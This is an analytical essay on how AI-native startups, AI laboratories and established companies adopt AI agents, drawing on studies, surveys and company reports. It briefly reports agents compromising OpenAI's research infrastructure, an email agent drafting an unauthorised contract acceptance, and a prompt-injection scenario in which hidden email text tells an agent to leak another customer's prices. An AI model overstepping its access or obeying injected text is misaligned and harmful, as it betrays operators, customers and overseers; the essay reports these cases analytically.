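AI startups have smaller teams than their peers but raise about as much money, at similar or higher valuations. They have roughly 20% more capital per employee, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent*. In the PitchBook sample, their valuation per employee is 76% higher. A company with a team 12% smaller and the same valuation would be worth only about 14% more per employee, so most of the 76% probably comes from investors valuing AI companies more highly. Valuations reflect what investors expect a company to become, and they can fall without any change in how the company works.

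### AI in the product or AI at work

Kim and Koning tested whether AI startups' small teams come from using AI in their work (the process channel) or from building AI into what they sell (the product channel). To test the process channel, they searched job advertisements for mentions of tools such as ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. AI startups named such tools 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming them didn't predict a smaller team or a flatter hierarchy.

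For the product channel, the study used a language model to classify companies by what they sell. Among the AI startups from Y Combinator, 43% sold products that automate a whole task, 24% products that help a worker do one, and 15% infrastructure for AI. Firms with AI in the product employed roughly ten fewer people than comparable firms. The difference was largest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI-native firms were about 70% smaller than their peers.

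Customers of the presentation company Gamma type a request and revise the slides with the software themselves, whereas a design agency needs people to discuss each job, draw the slides and revise them. The agency therefore needs more staff as it gains customers, even if its designers use AI. Meyer reports in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* that Gamma reached $50 million in annual revenue within two years with 30 employees, or about $1.7 million per employee.

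Meyer also repeats the paper's comparison of Legion Health, an AI psychiatry company with 28 employees, and Intellect, a mental health company with 446 employees and a network of human therapists. That comparison is less convincing, because Intellect may serve many more people.

The finding about products is fairly strong, but the test of AI at work is weak. A startup where everyone uses AI may not mention it in a job advertisement. The staff records also date from January 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Code and three months before OpenAI released Codex. At that time, AI at work mostly meant chatbots and tools that complete a programmer's code, so the study can't rule out that agents have since made teams smaller. *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment on 515 startups, also suggests that many firms hadn't yet found where AI would help them.

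### Why the pattern may not carry over

Every company in the study is a startup that investors chose to back, and investors may judge AI startups differently from others. They might fund three well-known AI researchers with no customers but expect a conventional team to have salespeople and revenue first. The founders and staff are unusual too. Burleigh reports that AI-native startups cluster in Silicon Valley and employ more men, more people with advanced degrees and more people from prestigious employers. Skilled, well-connected people might manage with a small team whatever they were building.

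Funding could also affect team size, since a startup with less money hires fewer people. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes research finding that venture capital firms whose portfolios were concentrated in the industries generative AI affects most made about 8% more investments, with first rounds about 12% smaller. Funding probably isn't the main explanation for Kim and Koning's results, since the AI startups they studied raised about as much as the others.

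The startups are also very young and small. A firm with 13 people needs few managers whatever its technology, so their flat hierarchy may partly result from their small size. Nobody yet knows whether these firms will stay flat if they grow to a thousand employees. Many of the startups also sell products that consist largely of AI, whereas a pump manufacturer can't move its main work into a language model. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations.

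*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that AI will lead to smaller new firms, while existing firms will mainly change which workers they employ. It cites studies in which firms that adopted AI moved away from routine jobs without reducing total employment. Headcount is therefore a poor test of whether a mainstream company is catching up.

### One program with no human-written code

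*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, gives the most detailed account of agents at work. In late August 2025, his team started building a new internal software product under the rule that no person would write any of the code. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines. The team had grown from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

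If a user reports that the program exports empty files, an engineer describes the problem to Codex in a sentence or two. Codex first reads a table of contents of about 100 lines, then opens the documents it needs, such as design decisions, product descriptions and plans for unfinished work. The team had tried putting all the instructions in one long file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date.

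All of this documentation is stored with the code, because Codex can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread or an engineer's memory. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and another agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Codex then starts a copy of the program, separate from the one people use, with its own logs and performance data. It operates this copy through a web browser, reproduces the empty export and records a video of it. Codex has a good deal of freedom in how to write the repair, but the team has divided the program into layers and set rules for which layers may depend on which others. Automatic checks reject code that breaks these rules, and the error message includes instructions for correcting it.

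After the repair, Codex runs the program again and records a second video to show that the export works. It reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until they have no more objections. People may review the change, but Codex can merge it without them and is supposed to involve a person only when a decision needs judgement.

Optional human review is risky, but it's hard to see how the team could have kept its pace otherwise. Even if all seven engineers had been there from the start, each would have had to read more than 1,300 lines every working day to cover the finished code once. Lopopolo writes that skipping most approval steps would be irresponsible in a slower project, but defends it here because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting for approval would hold up too much work.

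The method also created new work, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules, and agents now look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. This is only the developers' own guess, since no second team built the same program by hand, and their company sells Codex. Progress was slower than expected at first, while the engineers built the tools and documents that Codex lacked. The team began with an empty project, which few established companies can do, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results would transfer without similar preparation. He adds that nobody knows whether such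 a program will stay coherent over several years.

### Onboarding, sales and partnerships

Agents at AI-native firms also do work other than programming. OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) describes three of its customers. Basis, which makes agents for accounting firms, uses Codex to guide new employees through their first day. At Clay, which sells software for sales teams, an engineer set up an agent for each customer account, plus one that turns those agents' overnight notes into a list of priorities each morning. Exa Labs, which provides web search for AI agents, uses Codex to find other companies' software where its search could be useful and to write the code that connects the two.

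| Company | Where the context is written down | What the agent can use | How people control the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A skill containing the company's onboarding steps | The new employee's computer, to set up work accounts and tools | HR handles exceptions and updates the skill before the next group starts |
| Clay | A folder for each account | Customer records, email, chat and calls | The seller can check the original sources and decides what to do |
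| Exa | A defined workflow with priorities | Code repositories, Slack and Notion | Codex runs tests, and people review everything before release |

The reported savings are modest. Basis cut first-day onboarding from two hours to 30 minutes, which would free 150 hours a year if it hired 100 people. Clay's system saves one engineer about an hour of sorting email each night. OpenAI gives no error rates for any of the three. It also chose companies that sell AI products, whose staff presumably needed little persuading to use AI.

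### When people keep control

McKinsey interviewed leaders of 15 companies that have put AI at the centre of their work, from a four-person startup to large software platforms. McKinsey's *The seven operating truths of AI-native companies* reports that the companies' main difficulty was often access to knowledge rather than the quality of the model. Agents can't find information that nobody recorded, and they may answer confidently from an outdated document. Several companies therefore record their meetings and connect agents to the places where staff already write things down.

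Most of these companies are more cautious than Lopopolo's team about removing human review. One founder has staff do a process by hand until the repetition becomes painful, then automates it one step at a time. At a company that makes AI for doctors, an email agent drafted a reply accepting all the proposed changes to a contract, although the company still needed to negotiate them. An employee noticed before the message went out, and the company switched the agent off.

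The difference probably depends on how easily a firm can undo a mistake. Lopopolo's team can correct a faulty change to an internal program with another change an hour later, but a company can't easily take back its acceptance of a contract. Leaders in software and back-office work told McKinsey that AI could reliably do about 70% to 80% of the work, with people doing the rest. A health technology founder rejected a system that succeeded 85% to 90% of the time because he thought healthcare needed near perfection.

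Access rules depend on how much damage a leak could do. One biotechnology company sends public data to ordinary commercial models and sensitive data only to suppliers that agree not to keep it. It processes its most valuable research on its own machines.

McKinsey's account has no comparison group, so it can't show that these habits made the companies successful. Less successful companies may record their meetings too. Some of the figures are also less impressive than they sound. One marketplace says its advisers went from handling 50 deals at once to 3,000 each, but this counts deals in progress, not completed sales. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their claims.

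### Inside the laboratories

The AI laboratories have handed over more of their own work to AI than any of these startups are known to have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that it was over 90% by September 2026.

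The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, but perhaps close to 90% if one included scripts that people run once and throw away. The May 2026 figure covers merged code, so the rise from about half is real.

The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In its filing to go public, the company reported a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. TecStudio described this in a headline as a 45-fold increase in productivity, which is almost certainly wrong, since Anthropic wrote that even the eightfold figure overstated the productivity gain.

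Other measures show much smaller effects. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. One likely reason is that writing code is only one step in research, so the other steps still limit overall speed even when coding takes almost no effort.

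Human code review is one of those steps. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes it as Anthropic's new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

Research is moving to agents more slowly than programming is. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. The company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development gives that figure for August and under 1% for February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work done under human supervision. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

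OpenAI's staff use agents far more than its customers do. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at customer prices. Over a month of 21 working days, that comes to about $12,600, more than Ramp's top 1% of firms spent per employee in October.

Agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that a person there worked. Before June, their total running time was lower than the total time people worked. Running time is a poor measure of how much useful work an agent does, and people still had to guide the agents. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

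Agents have also changed how colleagues deal with each other. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. An Anthropic employee described a similar change with some regret, saying that each small favour people now ask of Claude is a lost chance to work with a colleague.

The laboratories are still working out how much access to give their agents. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and, on 20 July 2026, temporarily shut down the service where it trained models. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and one important kind of training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to comply.

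## Does the lead come from access to AI or from the company itself?

The AI laboratories owe part of their lead to access, since their staff can use models earlier than customers and without limits. Access explains much less of the gap between OpenAI's leading and typical customers, because both groups can buy the same models. The strongest evidence that other factors matter comes from an experiment with 515 startups that all had the same tools. The startups that also learned how other firms had reorganised around AI found 44% more uses for it and earned nearly twice as much revenue. Most of the other evidence about companies is correlational.

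### What the laboratories have that customers lack

Employees at an AI lab can try a model before it goes on sale and ask the people who built it what it does well. At OpenAI, they can also use it as much as they like.

Most companies probably can't afford that level of use. OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 worth of AI a day, and giving 1,000 employees the same amount would cost about $150 million a year. But cost is a poor explanation for very light use. The median firm on Ramp spent about $16 per employee in October, which is less than most office workers earn in an hour.

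Earlier access doesn't explain much of OpenAI's lead in using agents either. Customers could use Codex months before OpenAI's own engineers came to rely on it, yet in June 2026 outside engineers were still using it far less than OpenAI's engineers were.

Unlimited use wasn't enough even inside OpenAI, where lawyers faced no more limits than engineers but hardly used agents until early 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role increased their output of tokens 13-fold. Part of the reason for the delay may be that lawyers didn't have an agent they could comfortably use. Johnston and colleagues note that the first version of Codex ran only from a command line, where people type commands as programmers do, and that later versions worked in more places.

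Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing*, a summary of the same study, concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it. That may be true, but comparing OpenAI with outside organisations can't establish it, because OpenAI has too many advantages at once.

### Same models, different use

The 8.3-fold gap between OpenAI's leading and typical customers is more informative, because OpenAI sells both groups the same models. Their employees may still have unequal access, since one company may cap its staff's use of AI or refuse to connect it to company files, while another does neither. But each company sets these limits itself and could lift them without waiting for a better model.

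An experiment that Johnston and colleagues cite suggests that access to AI may change little by itself. Dillon and co-authors studied workers who received an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. It saved them time, especially on email, but the researchers found little evidence that it changed how many tasks people did or which ones. An agent that can complete whole tasks might change more than this assistant did.

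Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) make the strongest claim for the company's importance in *Enterprise AI Playbook*. They studied 51 cases of AI use at large organisations and found that some transformed their work in weeks while others took years with the same technology and for the same purposes. "The difference was never the AI model", they write, crediting readiness, processes and leadership instead. Case studies can't support the word "never". The faster companies may also have had cleaner data or more money, and it's easy to describe a company as ready once it has succeeded.

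Managers' communication also seems to matter. In research by Makridis that Yu and colleagues discuss, workers who clearly understood their organisation's plan for AI were more likely to use AI often. A clear plan might encourage people to use AI, but frequent users are also more likely to know the plan.

### Larger companies with bigger overheads

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise with companies that didn't. ChatGPT Enterprise is a paid version of ChatGPT that a company manages centrally for its staff. All five authors work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors.

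They matched customer accounts to stock market tickers, partly with a language model, and looked up the companies' finances in the Compustat database. To avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business, they used only a random sample of the matched customers. This left 417 adopters with usable records and 11,784 non-adopters. The table shows how the two groups differed in 2024.

| Median company | Adopters | Non-adopters |
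|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Market value | $5.0 billion | $316 million |
| Spending on research and development (R&D) | $113 million | $9.9 million |

Adopters' median R&D spending is about 11 times that of non-adopters, but their median revenue is also about 11 times as high, so these figures mostly show that adopters are bigger. Even within an industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to be adopters, a large difference given that adopters make up only about 3% of the companies compared.

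The researchers then tested whether adopters had invested more in their own organisation beforehand. As a rough measure they used selling, general and administrative expenses, which are a company's main overheads. They added up past spending while writing off a fifth of the total each year:

stock this year = 0.8 × stock last year + spending this year.

If a company spends $100 million every year and writes off 20% of its stock annually, the stock eventually levels off at $500 million, where the yearly write-off equals the new spending. For R&D, the researchers wrote off 15% a year.

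Companies with more overhead stock per employee in 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 or 2025. The estimate implies that a company with twice the stock per employee is about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt. Excluding technology companies and other research-heavy industries halves the estimate, which is then no longer statistically significant. The link between R&D and adoption is weaker but appears both with and without those industries.

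Because the stocks date from before ChatGPT, buying ChatGPT can't have caused them. Chatterji and colleagues think such spending may build the skills and management that make AI useful, but they don't present the link as causal. A simpler explanation is that companies with high overheads per employee have many office workers, for whom ChatGPT is most useful. That would also fit their finding that otherwise similar companies with more buildings and machinery per employee were less likely to adopt. The researchers could see only OpenAI's customers, so a bank whose staff all use Claude could count as a non-adopter.

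Companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise kept increasing their use of it. Total output tokens grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among customers that had joined by June 2025. These older customers therefore accounted for about half of the growth, and new customers for the rest. Nearly all of these tokens came from ChatGPT, so the growth mostly predates the shift to agents.

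AI use began growing faster in early 2026 among both long-standing and newer customers. If each company were learning at its own pace, the acceleration should have come earlier for those that joined earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affecting customers in general was probably responsible, and a better product is the most obvious explanation. So the technology may largely determine how fast use grows at all companies, even if company traits determine which ones use it most at any given time.

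Usage also varied widely between colleagues with the same kind of account. Six months after their company adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career workers who used it sent about eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Executives sent fewer than average. Some of the difference between companies could therefore come from the kinds of people they employ.

### What sets the largest companies apart

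Size matters less among S&P 500 companies. Yu and colleagues found that technology companies with deeper AI adoption tended to have more employees, but found no such link in other industries. This needn't contradict Chatterji and colleagues. Half of the S&P 500 records are for companies with 20,000 employees or more, so nearly all of these companies are big enough to afford AI. Also, one study measures whether companies buy ChatGPT, while the other measures whether they put AI into production, which is much harder.

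Deep adopters in the technology sector also had a higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Investors may expect AI to make these companies more profitable, or companies that were already promising may have adopted it first. In other sectors, the link wasn't statistically significant.

Neither spending on buildings and equipment nor revenue per employee rose consistently with AI adoption. Yu and colleagues suggest that most companies rent AI over the internet instead of building their own systems. If so, a lack of capital is unlikely to be holding back large companies, although it slowed the spread of electric motors and diesel locomotives.

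Technology companies with the highest adoption score had an average net profit margin of 17.4%, compared with 14.4% for those with the lowest and 12.4% for those in the middle. These averages pool ten years of data, and high scores were rare before 2023, so the comparison partly reflects differences between years. Profitable companies can also afford to experiment more.

### How remote work prepared some companies

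Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, goes beyond these correlations by looking for a cause outside the company's control. He argues that adopting one technology can leave a firm with skills and systems that make the next one easier to adopt, and he tested this with remote work during the pandemic and generative AI afterwards.

A company that likes new technology might adopt both remote work and AI, so simply comparing firms with and without remote work would be misleading. Schubert therefore looked for firms that had come under pressure to offer remote work. For example, two similar insurers in 2019 might both have many jobs that people could do from home, but one hires in a city where most other employers also have such jobs, and the other hires where few do. Once the pandemic began, the first insurer would have to offer more remote work to compete for staff. Schubert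 measured this pressure by multiplying how suitable a firm's own jobs were for remote work by how suitable jobs were in the places where it hired. He also controlled for each factor separately.

Using US job advertisements, he estimates that if a firm was pushed to advertise ten percentage points more of its jobs as remote in 2021–22, the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI was 0.4 percentage points higher by 2023–24. When he compares occupations within the same firm, the effect is 0.7 points. Both effects are large because only about 0.1% of the average firm's advertisements mentioned generative AI.

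The method works only if the pressure affected AI adoption through remote work alone, which is plausible but not certain. Cities with many jobs suited to remote work also tend to have many software companies, and an insurer there might hear about AI sooner or find it easier to hire people who understand it. Schubert's controls cover much of this, and he gets similar results when he measures the pressure with commuting times instead, but this is still weaker evidence than an experiment.

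The remote-work study also supports two explanations. Firms that adopted more remote work began to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills took up generative AI faster when it suited their work. This fits Schubert's idea that companies build up useful abilities. But the effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that remote work suited these firms badly and that they turned to AI to automate some of it. If so, difficulty with the earlier technology encouraged them to adopt the next one.

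Job advertisements are a narrow measure of AI use. They show when a firm wants AI skills or describes AI as part of a job, but they miss employees who quietly use a chatbot. The data also end in September 2024, before Codex or Claude Code existed.

### An experiment in which every firm had the same tools

*Mapping AI into Production*, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, provides the strongest causal evidence that the lead depends on more than access. The researchers ran the study in autumn 2025 in an online programme for young companies at the business school INSEAD.

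*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the registered plan by Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), describes grouping the startups by continent, progress so far and number of existing AI uses. A computer then randomly assigned each startup within a group to treatment or control. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, by Buteau, reports a final sample of 255 treated firms and 260 controls. The plan listed 585 enrolled startups, so about 70 are missing from the final sample, which would bias the results only if the treatment affected who stayed.

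Both groups received the same access to AI. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that each startup got about $25,000 in credits and partner tools, along with three hours of technical training a week. The median team had four people.

The groups differed in their weekly one-hour workshops. Control firms studied ordinary startup methods, such as how to define a target customer. Treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of the process before and after. FazeShift, for example, automated all eight steps of invoice collection, in which clerks had copied information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. People were left to deal with the exceptions.

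Nielsen gives another example of why the whole sequence matters. If a job has ten steps of equal length, making one step twice as fast saves only 5% of the time. A firm that uses AI only to write its emails faster may therefore notice little difference overall. The researchers use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding better uses.

The table shows the main results and how the researchers had classified each outcome in advance.

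| Outcome | Treated firms compared with controls | Place in the registered plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) | Primary |
| Paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely to gain them | Part of a primary index |
| Product launched | 4.7 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much | Secondary |
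| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | No change | Secondary |

The extra tasks were almost all internal work, such as building the product. Founders with technical training didn't gain more than others, which suggests that technical skill wasn't the main obstacle. The fall in capital was in the amount founders said they wanted to raise, so it doesn't show that they could manage on less.

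The revenue result is less certain than the rise in AI uses. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and the sums were small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, mentions one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, and a few successes of that size could noticeably raise the average. In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides points to a chart in which 46.6% of treated firms had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of controls. If the chart is right, the workshops helped some firms earn much more without increasing the share that earned anything.

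Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over the 2.7 extra uses, that multiplies revenue by about 1.9 (1.26^2.7), which is the workshops' entire effect on revenue. The estimate is therefore right only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses. If they also helped founders choose better uses or taught them something else about running a company, 26% is too high.

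Founders reported their own AI uses every week, and those who had just attended an AI workshop may have been more likely to notice and list them. Two people checked each entry for validity and repetition, and a third settled disagreements, but these checks can't recover uses that control firms forgot to mention. The workshops urged founders to apply AI across the company and showed them how others had done it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the examples.

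Because every firm had generous access, the experiment can't measure how much access matters. It does show that firms with equal access can still get quite different results, and that a few hours of well-chosen examples can change those results. The effect on AI use is modest compared with the 8.3-fold gap among OpenAI's customers. Uses and tokens aren't directly comparable, but a lack of examples probably doesn't account for most of that gap.

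It is also unclear whether the same workshops would help a mainstream company. A founder with three colleagues can change how everyone works within days, but a manager at an insurer would need several departments to agree.

### Where older industries are ahead

A survey by Economist Enterprise of more than 1,220 executives in eight industries complicates the idea that companies with digital origins are better at using AI. It included 150 executives from "digital native" companies, a broader category than AI-native firms. Mullen describes the results for the data company Databricks in *The AI scaling gap hiding in digital native companies*.

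Digital natives were above average in all eight business functions when the survey counted any AI deployed across a company's workflows. When it counted only AI that was "fully embedded", they led in only one function, research and product development. In finance they ranked seventh of the eight industries, nearly 13 percentage points behind media and entertainment. Telecom companies were ahead of them in five functions.

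The survey counted an AI system as fully embedded only if it had at least 100 users, monitoring, and a formal agreement on how reliably it must work. A startup with 30 employees could run its whole business on AI and still fail this test if only its own staff used the system. Telecom companies, by contrast, have many potential users and long experience running services to agreed standards. The survey is therefore better evidence of who manages AI formally than of who uses it most.

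Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If each industry supplied about 150 executives, a gap between two industries would need to be roughly ten points to be convincing. The gap in finance is that large, but telecom's lead in operations is just over eight points. The executives were also judging their own companies, and 84% said their returns on AI were ahead of plan. Databricks sells the kind of data systems that Mullen recommends as the solution, though she acknowledges that the survey doesn't prove why digital natives trail.

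Even so, the result is plausible, because young companies may be quicker to try AI in many places, while older ones may be better at turning a successful trial into a dependable system.

### Why large firms lead in adoption and small ones in depth

Large companies were ahead in using AI well before ChatGPT. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms and found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, though most very large firms did. Yet many of the heaviest users today are small startups.

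Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A firm usually counts as an adopter if any part of it uses AI. If each department has a chance p of using AI, independently of the others, a firm with n departments is an adopter with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each department independently has a 5% chance of using AI, and one department is enough to make a firm an adopter, then a firm with one department has a 5% chance of being an adopter and a firm with 20 has a 64% chance. The larger firm is far more likely to be an adopter, even though on average only 5% of departments use AI at either size. A large company can also spread the cost of choosing a supplier and checking its security over many more employees.

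Measures of depth, by contrast, tend to be lower at large companies when they divide use by all employees. Chatterji and colleagues found that among public companies using ChatGPT Enterprise, larger ones had fewer weekly users, messages and tokens per employee, but they found no comparable fall in messages per active user. The low figures at large companies therefore seem to come mainly from employees who don't use ChatGPT at all, perhaps because the company bought it for only some departments. The data include no private startups, however.

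Kim and Koning found that AI-native startups have engineer-heavy teams, which probably helps them use AI more deeply. It probably also helps that their founders chose products and ways of working with AI in mind. But being small doesn't by itself lead a firm to use AI deeply, since most small businesses don't use AI at all.

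## What holds established companies back?

An employee can set up an AI agent in minutes, but a large company may need many months to make it part of routine work. Lawyers and security staff have to approve the agent, someone has to connect it to old software and scattered data, and the people who do the job have to explain how they do it. Among companies that already use agents, the most commonly named obstacle is connecting them to existing systems. In one US state, most companies with no plans to use AI say it doesn't apply to them.

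### From a salesperson's wish to routine use

Suppose a salesperson at a pump manufacturer with 5,000 employees wants an AI agent to write proposals for returning customers. This example is invented, but executives and investors describe real companies getting stuck at the same points. They rarely say how long each step takes, so the delays are easier to list than to add up.

The company first has to decide to buy the agent, which can take time. Amodei told Patel that executives at a large company might have to justify spending $50 million on Claude Code, explain the decision to managers two levels down, and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. He also said many customers were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they found the product so useful. So this delay can be shorter when a company badly wants the product.

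Choosing a product takes time too. In the a16z Show podcast episode *AI Inside the Enterprise* (2026), Levie describes companies that can't decide between two or three designs, which differ in, for example, whether agents run on the company's own cloud. AI suppliers overtake each other so often that companies fear committing to the wrong design, especially if they have done so before, and this fear can delay a purchase. Casado adds that some boards demanded AI, got a central project that nobody understood, and became wary after it failed.

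The legal, security and compliance departments then review the product. The lawyers might ask who is liable if the agent quotes the wrong price, and the security team might ask what happens to customers' data. According to *AI Is Ready. Enterprises Are Not. Vendors Need to Fix It* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, companies that stall after a successful trial often do so because one of these departments raised a problem that the product's designers hadn't prepared for. IDC gives no figures for how often this happens or how long it takes to resolve.

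Much of the delay may be time spent in queues. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the three reviews takes three days of work after three weeks in a queue. If each review joins its queue only after the previous one ends, the agent waits almost 11 weeks for nine days of work. Doing all three at once would cut the wait to under four weeks, but a more capable agent wouldn't shorten it.

The security team has good reason to be careful. An email that looks like a customer's inquiry could contain hidden text telling the agent to reply with another customer's prices. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a model reads its instructions and the email as one stream of text. A speaker in StationLM's *The Agent Era* (2026), a transcript of another conversation among Levie, Sinofsky and Casado, says he knows of no way to guarantee that a model won't reveal confidential information it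 has read. The company can limit what the agent reads, but the agent can then do less.

Agents can also do damage by accident. The same speakers imagine a company where 5,000 employees' agents work in shared folders, and one agent moves a file while another is editing it. A startup with few customers and records can accept more of this risk than a bank. But security is only one of several obstacles, and companies can be careful about it and still use AI heavily. OpenAI reports that its heaviest-using customers set clear rules for what agents can access, when they can act and how people review riskier decisions.

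Approval alone doesn't give the agent the information it needs. An agent with the same access as the salesperson may be unable to open the current price list, because she has always asked a colleague to send it. Levie thinks this is common in older companies, where official permissions don't match what people need for their work. A person knows whom to ask, but an agent may stop or use an outdated list it can open.

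The problem grows with the number of sources. If a proposal draws on five sources, and the agent has an 80% chance of getting access to each within a month, it has a 33% chance of having all five by then (0.8^5, assuming the chances are independent).

Casado would give the agent its own account and email address, like a new employee, because companies have spent decades building controls for people who make mistakes. Levie agrees in part, but points out that nobody has written down which colleague knows what. The agent's owner would also be responsible for everything it did, so they would probably want to watch it more closely than they would watch a colleague.

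The prices may also be in an old order system that the agent can't easily use. The speakers in the StationLM transcript discuss SAP, whose software runs finance and operations at many large companies. Some of the knowledge in such a system is in its screens and the way people use them, so an agent that reads only the stored data might miss a discount that the order screen applies.

One of the speakers had recently told a group of finance and technology chiefs that connecting systems would get much easier. About six of them told him afterwards that he had lost all credibility. They feared that employees would create new connections and damage the company's main records. A read-only connection is much safer, since a mistake might spoil a report but can't change an order. The pump manufacturer could start with a read-only connection and have the salesperson enter orders herself.

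An agent can also operate old software through its screens, as a person does. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that models weren't yet good enough at this, which was holding back deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. What companies call an integration problem can therefore be partly a limit of the AI, though newer models are probably better.

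Once the agent has access to everything, someone has to tell it how to do the job. A speaker in the transcript, whom Creative Reason identifies as Sinofsky, says that if 50 people work on marketing a large product line, probably only one could draw a flow chart of how they make the marketing plan. The number is his guess, but the difficulty seems real. A salesperson may know that one customer always gets free delivery and another dislikes long proposals, but never have thought of these as rules. Sinofsky expects agents to need much less explanation soon, as they come with more knowledge of ordinary marketing work, but that won't include what a company's salespeople know about particular customers.

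Few companies seem to have changed their routines much. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the state Department of Commerce's analysis of answers to the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI, reports that most businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it. Among the few that had, the most common changes were new workflows and staff training.

Training can be very quick for people who want the tool. Engineers at Doctolib, a European healthcare technology company, set up Claude Code themselves in under five minutes, according to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Learning when to trust an agent takes longer, and some employees don't want to use one. In *Why your employees aren't using AI*, Jones (2026) cites Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who didn't use AI had ethical objections or worried about privacy and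 security. More training wouldn't necessarily persuade them.

Finally, someone has to check the agent's work. Amodei gave an example in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe. He said that writing up a clinical trial normally takes about nine weeks, but that in work with the drug company Novo Nordisk, Claude did it in five minutes and a person then took a few days to check it. If the check took three working days, the drafting became more than 4,000 times faster and the whole job about 15 times faster, with human review taking up nearly all the remaining time.

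Some employees avoid most of these steps by using AI for work without any formal decision by the company. A salesperson can paste a customer's email into a chatbot, but she can't connect an unapproved agent to the order system. This may be one reason AI use is widespread but light.

### What companies say in surveys

Companies name quite different obstacles in different surveys, largely because researchers ask companies at different stages of adoption. In late 2025, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed technical leaders, many of whose companies already used AI agents. Eurostat asked firms that had at least considered AI, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. The Census Bureau asked businesses that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce published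 the answers for its state.

| Survey | Who answered | Obstacles named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Material, late 2025 | More than 500 US technical leaders | Integration with existing systems 46%, implementation costs 43%, data access and quality 42%, change management 39% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least 10 employees that had considered AI | Lack of expertise 70%, unclear legal consequences 54%, data protection 53%, AI not useful 18% |
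| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI | Not applicable 63%, lack of knowledge about 22%, privacy or security about 22%, cost about 7%, lack of skilled workers about 6% |

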